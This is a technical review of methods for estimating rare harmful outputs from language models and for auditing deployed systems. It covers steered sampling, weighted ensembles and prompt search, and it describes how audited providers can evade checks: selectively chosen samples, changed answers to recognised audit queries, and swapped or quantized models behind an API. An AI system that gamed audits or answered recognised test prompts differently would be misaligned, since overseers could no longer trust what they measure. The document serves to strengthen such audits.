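*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a small sample can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five safety-trained models. They used no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and 10,000 times with random sampling. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

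| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it did so for more.

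The right-hand column counts requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it doesn't measure how often answers are harmful. A request with a 0.03% chance of drawing a harmful answer would count 95% of the time. The column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of the requests that a model never answers harmfully would also count. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. An auditor could check by reading the flagged answers, which are few for the rarest cases.

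### Weights that lead back to the ordinary model

Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so the researchers also estimated each rate by importance sampling. Their proposal is a steered version of the model under test, which gives harmful answers more often. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the ordinary model and q(x) its probability under the steered one, the estimate from k steered answers is

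(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for the rest. The normalising constant is exactly 1 here, because p and q are both complete probability distributions.

These weights recover the ordinary model's distribution. That model rarely gives harmful answers, so harmful answers have small weights. In the running example, by contrast, the weights make harmful answers more common.

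Suppose the ordinary model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and a steered version gives them 20% of the time. A harmful answer has weight 0.001/0.2, or 0.005, and any other answer has weight 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. Of 500 steered answers, about 100 are harmful. An auditor who treated them as a sample from the ordinary model would overestimate its rate of harmful answers by a factor of 200. The weighted estimate is 100 · 0.005/500, which is the correct 0.1%.

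Rejection sampling would also correct the sample, but it would remove almost all the harmful answers the auditor wanted to see. The harmless answers have the largest weight, 1.25, so the sampler keeps all 400 of them but keeps each harmful answer with a probability of only 0.4%. This leaves a faithful sample of about 400 answers from the ordinary model, and two times in three that sample contains no harmful answers.

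In this idealised case, 500 weighted answers estimate the harmful rate with a relative standard error of 9%. Plain sampling would need about 125,000 answers to do the same. The reduction in sample size was smaller in the study, partly because real harmful answers don't all have the same weight. Importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but also makes the weights more uneven, so the researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose a setting for each model.

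The paper compares estimates from 1,000 steered answers with estimates from 10,000 plain ones, and the two agree for most requests. The comparison leaves out, however, every request with no harmful answer among its plain samples, about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. The remaining reference values are also rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The check therefore supports estimates down to about one in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the paper reports a probability of five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm. Such an estimate could easily be far too low if the steered model rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the ordinary model would give.

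The method also worked for milder failures. On 20 questions designed to invite flattery and 20 designed to invite made-up facts, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as those from plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

Each estimate applies to one exact wording. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 versions. An auditor who tests a single wording can therefore get a precise estimate that is of little use when the next user words the request differently.

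### Weighted ensembles

Importance sampling needs a second model to serve as the proposal. Weighted ensembles, which researchers first developed in 1996 to simulate proteins, draw every token from the ordinary model and change only how many times it continues each partial answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted the method to text. It starts with N empty answers, each with weight 1/N, and lets the model extend them. At regular checkpoints it does the following:

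1. Sort the partial answers into bins, so that those in the same bin seem about equally likely to lead to the behaviour.
2. Allocate about the same number of places to every occupied bin.
3. Fill each bin's places by drawing from its partial answers with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.

The estimated probability is the total weight of the finished answers that show the behaviour. Copying never changes the total weight of a bin, so the estimate is right on average for any choice of bins, though poorly chosen bins make it noisier.

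In the running example, suppose again that 2% of the base model's answers share an opening, that 5% of those turn out harmful, and that no other answers do. Of 1,000 partial answers, about 20 have this opening. If they form their own bin, they get 500 places, each with a weight of 0.02/500, or 0.00004. About 25 of the 500 become harmful answers, with a total weight of 0.001, which is the correct base rate of 0.1%. Plain sampling of 1,000 answers would have found about one harmful answer. To estimate the harmful share under the target, the auditor multiplies each final weight by the reward weight. Counting answers without weights would give 25 harmful answers in 1,000, or 2.5%, which is wrong for both the base model and the target.

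Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from the TinyStories-33M model. For one opening, they estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 in 100,000 from a reference run of about a million stories. They ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. They measured success by dividing the variance of plain sampling by the variance of the method, so values above 1 mean an improvement.

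| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best bins | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, bins from the toxicity score alone | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |
| Steered importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.5 |

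The paper gives no gains for the last two methods, so the values shown for them were calculated in the same way as the others. By this measure, only the weighted ensemble with good bins did better than plain sampling. The best bins grouped partial answers by the model's internal activations early on and by toxicity score later, when there was enough text to score. Even with these bins, the standard deviation exceeded the average, so a single run is unreliable. The averages don't distinguish the methods, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories and could itself be off by half.

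The best version is also less likely to return an estimate of zero. It did so in about 3% of runs, whereas a set of 14,336 plain samples would contain no toxic story, and so give an estimate of zero, 84% of the time.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the weighted ensemble came closer to the reference values than the authors' own runs of steered importance sampling in all three categories detailed in the main text. It improved on plain sampling only in the rarest category, illegal goods, which has a reference rate of 0.25%. For the other two, with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, plain samples would have been at least as precise.

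Auditors often change their definition of a behaviour after reading some transcripts, and weighted ensembles handle such changes particularly well. In another TinyStories test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the existing weighted ensembles stayed within 15% of the new value. Estimates from the two other methods were about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

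### Searching through prompts alone

An auditor outside the company that built a model usually sees only prompts and answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only these. RareTrap varies the prompt rather than the answer, using a small public model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, which need not make sense. It then scores each answer's severity, for instance by its length.

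RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. It runs short Markov chains from these 100 to find 900 more prompts whose answers are at least as severe, then repeats the selection on the combined 1,000. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

The researchers estimated the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would give an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. Three rounds raised the minimum length to 878, then 1,719, then 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last 1,000 prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which gave an estimate of 0.1³ · 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 calls to the model. Plain sampling with the same number of calls would have found about one such answer. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. For ten models with public weights, the estimates for overlong or endlessly repetitive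 answers ranged from 0.04% to 100%.

In four tests, RareTrap's average estimates agreed with direct sampling. But both behaviours get worse gradually, so each round can build on the last, whereas a behaviour that is either present or absent would offer no intermediate steps. The probabilities also apply only to the artificial prompts. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often users would see these failures.

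### Estimates without any sightings

Some methods estimate a behaviour's probability without producing the behaviour. Wu and Hilton gave random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers, which always output the most probable next token. They estimated how often the models would output a particular token, for tokens with output probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

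Their main method of this kind runs the model on random inputs and records its internal activations just before the output. It splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n recorded activations give n² artificial ones. The 65,536 model runs they allowed give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to look for one-in-a-billion events. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

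Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling over inputs worked better. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns zero.

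They propose fitting a distribution to the activations, then moving through it in rounds, as RareTrap does with prompts, towards activations that would make the model output the chosen token. This method had a lower squared error on a logarithmic scale than the recombination method on all three models. But recombination tends to overestimate, so it did better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer recombination.

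The evidence covers single tokens in tiny models, a much simpler case than a harmful answer of several paragraphs. These methods also give an auditor nothing to read, because an artificial activation need not correspond to any text.

Logit Path Extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri describe in a forum post, generates whole answers from a blend of the audited model's next-token scores and those of a less safe variant, rather than from the audited model alone. Harmful answers are common when the blend is close to the variant and become rarer as it approaches the audited model. In their tests, the logarithm of the harmful rate fell roughly in a straight line once the rate was below 50%, so they fitted a line and extended it to estimate the audited model's rate.

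For example, if the rate is 10% halfway along the path and 1% at seven tenths, the line gives 0.03% at the end. If the rate fell twice as fast after that point, the true value would be 0.001%, and more samples from the blends already measured would not reveal the error. Importance sampling has no such systematic error as the sample grows, provided the proposal can produce every relevant answer.

The post claims that the method needs 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling for Qwen 3 4B. This figure measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurately it estimates rates. The test took prompts with no harmful answer in 100 samples and measured how well the method predicted which would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with a harmful answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen prompt without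 one. Estimates that were all ten times too high would get the same score. The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew its samples directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. For now, the method looks useful for deciding which prompts to sample more.

### Natural-looking examples

A developer who wants to fix a failure may care more about seeing it happen than about its exact rate. BLOOM-WILT is an automated auditing system built to produce such examples. One language model invents scenarios, holds conversations with the model under audit, scores the transcripts and revises its approach in later rounds. During the conversations, the system tilts the audited model's word choices towards the behaviour, but excludes tokens to which the model would otherwise assign very low probability.

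In its developers' tests on four small models and eight behaviours, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than the basic system in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. When Qwen3.5-4B was tested for encouraging self-harm, the average score for how strongly the behaviour appeared rose from 51% to 100%. The average probability of each token under the unmodified model didn't fall, so the answers still read like the model's own.

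How often the model shows the behaviour depends on the total probability of all the answers that show it, which none of these figures measures. A score of 100% means that the search succeeded in every scenario, not that the model usually behaves this way. The token probabilities only give the probability of a single answer. If they average 40% (as a geometric mean), a particular 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, but so would an ordinary answer of the same length.

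### Three products of an audit

An audit can provide a behaviour's frequency, a representative set of transcripts, or an example showing that the behaviour exists. The methods differ in which of these they provide and what access they need.

| Method | Access needed | Frequency | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Prompts and answers | Yes, if well above 1/m | Representative |
| Steered importance sampling | Model internals and token probabilities | Yes | Representative only after unweighting |
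| Weighted ensemble | Continuation of partial answers, and internals for the best bins | Yes | Representative only after unweighting, with shared openings |
| RareTrap | Prompts and answers | For its own prompts only | Severe cases, correlated |
| Activation methods | Model internals | Single tokens, tiny models | None |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Token scores from the model and a less safe variant | Accuracy not yet tested | From the blended models |
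| BLOOM-WILT | Token probabilities | No | Examples only |

An auditor can estimate how often a behaviour occurs without unweighting, by adding up the weights of the outputs that show it. When the behaviour is common in the original model but rare in the reweighted one, this is far more precise than counting in an unweighted sample. For a reward-tilted model like the one in the running example, counting after rejection sampling usually takes less computation, as the previous section showed.

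If transcripts are sampled from a distribution other than the model's own, they need unweighting to be representative. Which outputs to unweight depends on what the auditor wants the set to represent. An impression of the model as a whole requires unweighting all the outputs together, but to learn what its rare failures look like, it is better to unweight only the harmful answers.

Suppose 0.1% of the ordinary model's answers are harmful, with 0.09% vague and 0.01% detailed, while the steered version gives vague harmful answers 5% of the time and detailed ones 15% of the time. A batch of 500 steered answers would contain about 25 vague and 75 detailed harmful answers, which makes the typical failure look much worse than it is. Dividing each type's ordinary probability by its steered probability gives weights of 0.018 for vague answers and 0.00067 for detailed ones. Rejection sampling keeps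 each harmful answer with probability equal to its weight divided by 0.018, the larger weight. This leaves all 25 vague answers and about three detailed ones, close to the ordinary model's ratio of nine to one. Getting 28 harmful answers directly from the ordinary model would take about 28,000 draws. The smaller set doesn't show how common harmful answers are, so the auditor has to report the 0.1% alongside it.

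One example with a nonzero weight is enough to show that a behaviour exists, even without unweighting or an accurate weight. If the audited system is a base model with a filter that gives all cursing weight zero, a base-model transcript containing a curse word is not evidence that the system curses. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, so the auditor should also check that the example is plausible for the audited model, for instance by comparing its token probabilities with those of ordinary answers. If a search finds nothing, the limit of 3/m applies to the distribution searched, which may be very different from the one under audit.

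## Whether the audited distribution is the deployed one

A sampler can be exact for the auditor's target distribution even when that distribution differs from the deployed one. The auditor's reward model may differ slightly from the developer's, or the auditor's proposal may give zero probability to some of the deployed system's answers. The deployed system may also apply a further selection step before users see an answer, and a company that supplies its own transcripts may have chosen them selectively. None of these differences can be detected from the acceptance rate or the effective sample size, because both depend only on the weights the auditor uses.

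### Errors in the weights

Suppose the developer trained with reward r, and the auditor uses r + δ, where δ(x) is the error for output x. The auditor's weight is then

e^{(r(x) + δ(x))/β} = w(x) · e^{δ(x)/β}.

An error that is the same for every output cancels, but a low temperature magnifies errors that differ between outputs. At a temperature of 0.05, overrating one output by 0.1 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. If no error exceeds ε in either direction, the auditor's probability for any output is within a factor of e^{2ε/β} of the correct one. Half of the exponent comes from the output's own weight and half from Z. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is about 55.

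In the running example, the temperature is 1 and harmful answers have a reward of 4.61. If the auditor's reward model scores them one point too low, their weight is 36.8 and their share drops from 7.2% to 2.8%; if it scores them one point too high, their share rises to 17.3%. As with the mistaken judge in the first section, the error is hard to detect on base-model answers, where it averages 0.001.

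The temperature has a similar effect. A temperature 10% too low gives a harmful share of 10.9%, and one 10% too high gives 5.0%.

The auditor also needs the right reference model. Khalaf and colleagues note that this is typically a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so an auditor who starts from the raw pretrained model applies the weights to the wrong probabilities. If the wrong model gives harmful answers half as often as the right one, the auditor will calculate their share under the target as 3.7%. Even if the auditor has the correct reward, temperature and reference model, the trained policy may not have reached its optimum.

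Weights from a classifier can be wrong too. The ratio c/(1 − c) used by Grover and colleagues rises steeply as c approaches 1, so lowering c from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the weight from 99 to 49. In a one-dimensional test, their classifier clearly missed the ideal probabilities when it had few training examples and came closer with more. They suggest retraining it on resampled data to get confidence intervals for the weights. An auditor could unweight with several of these retrained classifiers and compare the results, although none can learn about a behaviour that the training data lack.

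Grover and colleagues also derive when reweighting improves a model. It brings the base model closer to the real distribution, as measured by KL(real‖model), exactly when the average log weight of real outputs exceeds the log of the average weight of the base model's outputs. The last line of their derivation reverses the sign. In an audit, the deployed outputs take the place of the real ones.

If the deployed system in the running example matches the target, the average log weight of its outputs is 0.723, which exceeds log Z (0.334) by 0.390. If the system also has a filter that catches nine in ten harmful answers and requests new ones, the excess is only 0.122. The condition holds in both cases, so it shows only that the weighted model describes the outputs better than the base model does. Comparing the measured average with the predicted 0.723 is more informative. The filter lowers the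 average by about 0.27, and the standard error with 1,000 deployed outputs is about 0.04, so the filter would be easy to detect.

### Outputs the proposal cannot produce

Language models often sample with truncation. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable next tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. An output that contains an excluded token has probability zero under the truncated proposal, so reweighting cannot recover it, whatever the weight, cap or pool size.

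Reweighting can then at best produce the target restricted to the outputs that can still be sampled. This restriction raises the probability of each remaining output, so the total variation distance from the full target is exactly the target probability of the missing outputs. Suppose again that all harmful answers share a first token with base probability 2%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes this token if more probable tokens already add up to 95%. Answers that start with this token make up 8.5% of the target, so the distance is at least 0.085 and the harmful share is zero.

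Over a long answer, truncation can remove most of the distribution. If it excludes 5% of the probability at every step, only 0.6% of the untruncated model's 100-token answers contain no excluded tokens. The loss is usually minor because most of the lost texts have close counterparts that say the same thing in more common words, but it matters when a behaviour depends on an unusual word or opening.

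The diagnostics for quasi-rejection sampling do not reveal outputs that the proposal cannot produce. Eikema and colleagues correctly state that the bound levels off at the total probability of these outputs under the target, but they estimate the bound from proposal draws. The estimate of Z from those draws leaves out the same outputs, so as the cap rises, the estimated distance falls to zero even if the true distance does not. In their paraphrasing experiment, the proposal allowed only the 30 most probable tokens at each step, so the near-zero distance for one of the three test sentences covers only paraphrases that this proposal could produce.

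Which outputs the proposal must be able to produce depends on the weights. Grover and colleagues point out that with exact density ratios, it only has to cover outputs that contribute to the quantity being estimated. For a harmful rate, those are the harmful answers. Reward weights require broader coverage because the auditor must also estimate Z. If the proposal in the running example gave harmful answers at the usual rate but an ordinary answer wherever the base model would flatter, the estimated harmful share would be about 9%.

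The opposite mistake is to audit without truncation when the deployed system truncates. The sample then contains answers that no user could receive.

### Prompts with different normalising constants

A language model's policy is a separate distribution for each prompt q:

π(x|q) = p(x|q) · w(q, x) / Z(q).

Suppose an auditor draws equally many answers to every prompt, pools them, and unweights the pool with a single maximum weight. Answers to a prompt q are kept at a rate proportional to its constant Z(q), so prompts with a large constant are overrepresented. Two equally common prompts with constants 1 and 9 make up 10% and 90% of the final sample. If the policy gives harmful answers to the first prompt 20% of the time and never to the second, the correct average is 10%, but the pooled sample gives 2%.

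These differences between constants may be arbitrary. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes Z(q) but not the policy. Training a reward model only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt does not determine this number. At a temperature of 0.05, adding 0.11 to each reward multiplies Z(q) by about nine.

To avoid the problem, the auditor can continue rejection sampling for each prompt until that prompt has its intended number of answers or, with SIR, use a separate pool for each prompt. Someone who keeps the weights should compute the self-normalised average for each prompt and then average over prompts. Pooling is correct in collider physics, where Z is a rate and processes with a larger Z occur more often, but users choose their prompts without regard to the reward model.

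### Selection between the model and the user

Many systems serve best-of-n answers, so an auditor who samples the underlying model studies a different distribution from the one users see. In the running example, selecting one of 16 candidates raises the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 1.6%.

Results for one number of candidates do not apply to another, and developers have reason to change the number. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses measurements of true quality to choose the number of candidates or the selection temperature. A developer who retunes either setting after an audit changes what users receive without changing the model or the reward.

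Filters usually have the opposite effect. With the filter that catches nine in ten harmful answers, the measured share of 0.8% is correct for the product's users, but the share is about nine times higher for a customer who gets the same model without the filter. An audit report should therefore specify the model, the number of candidates, the selection rule, the filters and the truncation settings.

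### Samples chosen by the audited company

A company that selects its own sample can make it look representative. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how to do this for decisions about people. Its algorithm chooses a sample to publish in which two groups receive positive decisions about equally often. Among the samples that meet this condition, it picks the one closest to the full dataset, measured by how far the data points would have to move to turn one set into the other.

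In a simulated example, a lender approved applicants above an income threshold that was lower for one group, so the approval rates differed by 20 percentage points. The lender published 200 of 1,000 records. The detector had 200 independent records of applicants, without the lender's decisions, and used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to compare incomes overall and within each group. Over 100 repetitions, the published sample showed a gap of less than 10 points. With the best setting, each test rejected it about 5% of the time, as often as a test at this significance level would reject an honest sample. A simpler method, which only fixed the number of records in each category, was easier to detect.

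Fukuchi and colleagues got similar results when they selected 2,000 of 4,000 criminal-risk scores from Florida, using a distance measure in place of the tests. A limitation of all these experiments is that the detector could not query the decision-maker. An auditor who can query a language model is better off than that detector, but one who only compares prompts is worse off, because a company can replace each harmful transcript with a harmless answer to the same prompt.

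Companies can also change their answers when they recognise an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. By the paper's calculation, a company facing a fairness audit of 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, can hide a gap one percentage point above the permitted level by changing only two answers.

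One defence is to include queries whose correct answers the auditor already knows, called canaries. If the company changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

If a company changes two in every 400 answers, the chance that it changes at least one canary, a query whose answer the auditor already knows, is only 10% with 20 perfectly disguised canaries and 39% with 100. This calculation assumes that a disguised canary is as likely to be changed as any other query. A company that hides harmful answers changes only those, so canaries with ordinary answers would never catch it. Language models also vary their answers, so the auditor needs to know how often a prompt draws a given kind of answer. If a prompt draws harmful answers 30% of the time through the public product, 20 harmless answers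 in a row from the same model during the audit would have a probability of only 0.08%.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit queries in a much larger set. The company answers every query, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to retrieve selected answers without revealing which ones, so the company can no longer fit its changes to one known sample. With 200 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of 5 percentage points from chance alone, so a company that wants to pass reliably has to change many more answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that this increase is substantial, which makes detection by canaries more likely.

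*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to stop a company from choosing which existing records it reveals. The company first registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every record with several independent servers. A public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, then determines which records the company must reveal. Anyone can check that the revealed records match their fingerprints and are the ones the random numbers selected. If each record has a 10% chance of selection, the sample includes at least one of fifty bad records more than 99% of the time, but it includes a single bad record only 10% of the time.

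A company could still register the same data several times and publish the most favourable draw. If ten of 1,000 records are bad, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten, but the chance that at least one of five such samples misses them all is 88%. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the servers accept only one registration under a name agreed in advance. A developer who unweights its own outputs could use the same scheme. It would register all draws and weights first, then take the random numbers for rejection sampling from the public source.

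The scheme does not show that the registered set is complete. If the company deletes its harmful transcripts before registering the rest, even a perfectly random sample will omit them. An auditor could test for this by holding conversations through ordinary user accounts before registration and then asking the company to reveal those records.

### Testing which model an API serves

Many auditors reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which returns answers but doesn't show what produced them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the API's answers with reference answers from a known copy of the model. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

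E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are reference answers, y and y′ are API answers to the same prompt, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The statistic is zero if the two distributions are identical. Because it depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, it can also be zero when they differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely to save computation, and watermarking adds a hidden statistical signal to the text. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time.

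Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag means the answers differ from those of the published model, but it doesn't identify the cause. One author co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed; the paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication.

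*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found such tests less reliable. On smaller models, the same statistic detected quantization less than 20% of the time. Classifiers trained on 10,000 texts per model version did no better than guessing (48.7% to 51.7% accuracy), although earlier work had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test prompts and answer them with the genuine one.

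Another method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks an API answer among a set of reference answers by a score the auditor chooses. If they all come from the same distribution, the API answer is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the score. The paper evaluates the test on quantized, jailbroken, fine-tuned and replaced models, and compares it with older tests on three public APIs.

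All these tests are better at detecting broad changes than rare behaviours. If two models differ only in 0.1% of their answers, a sample of 250 answers has a 22% chance of containing an affected one. No test with a 5% false-alarm rate can then detect the difference more than 27% of the time. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that two models have the same rate of harmful answers.

### Checks an auditor can run

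The simplest check is to estimate how common a feature is from all the weighted draws, including rejected ones, and compare that with its frequency in the unweighted sample. In the running example with a cap of 4, the harmful share is 0.31% in the unweighted sample, while 100,000 weighted draws give an estimate of 7.2% with a standard error of 0.7 points. This check reveals a low cap, lost overweights or deleted duplicates, but not a wrong reward, because both figures use the same weights.

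A classifier can detect differences that the auditor didn't think of. The auditor trains it to tell the unweighted sample from deployed outputs, then measures its accuracy on new examples. If half the examples come from each source, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. An accuracy of 60% means that the distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. If the deployed system matched the target and the auditor's sample came from the sampler with a cap of 4, even the best possible classifier would reach only about 53%, and distinguishing this from guessing would take roughly 850 test outputs. An accuracy near 50% may mean only that the classifier is poor, and a high accuracy may reflect harmless differences in formatting.

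An auditor can check whether the sampler has converged by repeating the procedure with a larger cap or pool. Doubling the pool from 10 to 20 raises the harmful share from 0.89% to about 1.6%, which clearly shows that a pool of 10 is too small. But if neither run draws a harmful answer, the results will agree and the auditor will learn nothing about convergence.

The auditor should also sort the outputs by weight and read those at the top of the list. In a typical batch of 1,000 base-model draws, the single harmful answer carries 7% of the total weight, so it appears there. Reading the top outputs is a quick way to find ones that the reward model badly overrates. Bad outputs that the model underrates will be far down the list, so it also helps to score the same batch with a second reward model.

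An auditor can test the whole sampling procedure by planting a behaviour of known frequency. For example, the auditor replaces 0.1% of the base model's draws with a marked, harmless text and gives it weight 100. An exact sample of 1,000 should contain about 67 copies, while the sampler with a cap of 4 returns about three. This tests whether the procedure can find something this rare with a weight this large, but not whether the weights of real outputs are correct.

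The auditor can also compute the probability of each deployed output under the proposal. If that probability is zero, the proposal can never produce the output. If none of 1,000 independent deployed outputs has probability zero, the auditor can be 95% confident that such outputs make up at most about 0.3% of the deployed distribution. With a record of all candidates and their rewards, the auditor can repeat the selection step and check whether it gives the answers that users received.

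| Check | Detects | Misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted and unweighted frequencies | Low caps, lost overweights, deleted duplicates | Wrong weights, missing support | Rewards and rejected candidates; log-probabilities if the proposal is not the base model |
| Classifier | Common differences from any cause | Rare behaviours, subtle changes | Outputs only, from both sources |
| Larger cap or pool | A sampler that has not converged | Wrong weights, missing support, behaviours never drawn | Rewards and further draws; log-probabilities as above |
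| Largest weights | Overrated outputs, bookkeeping errors | Underrated outputs, behaviours never drawn | Rewards; log-probabilities as above |
| Planted behaviour | Loss of rare outputs with large weights | Wrong weights for real outputs | Control of the draws and their weights |
| Proposal probability of deployed outputs | Missing support | Very rare gaps | Deployed outputs and log-probabilities |
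| Repeated selection | Undeclared filters or selection rules | Candidates deleted from the record | Rewards and rejected candidates |

Only a comparison with deployed outputs can show that the auditor has the wrong reward, temperature or reference model, so an auditor should collect some of these outputs even when the rest of the audit uses the base model. The other kinds of access are harder to get. Cai and colleagues compared eleven API providers in March 2025 and found that four returned no log-probabilities. The other seven returned them for the tokens their own systems generated, but an auditor can score a text from elsewhere only if the interface also accepts it. Rewards and rejected candidates normally have to come from the developer, who should register them before learning which ones the auditor will inspect.
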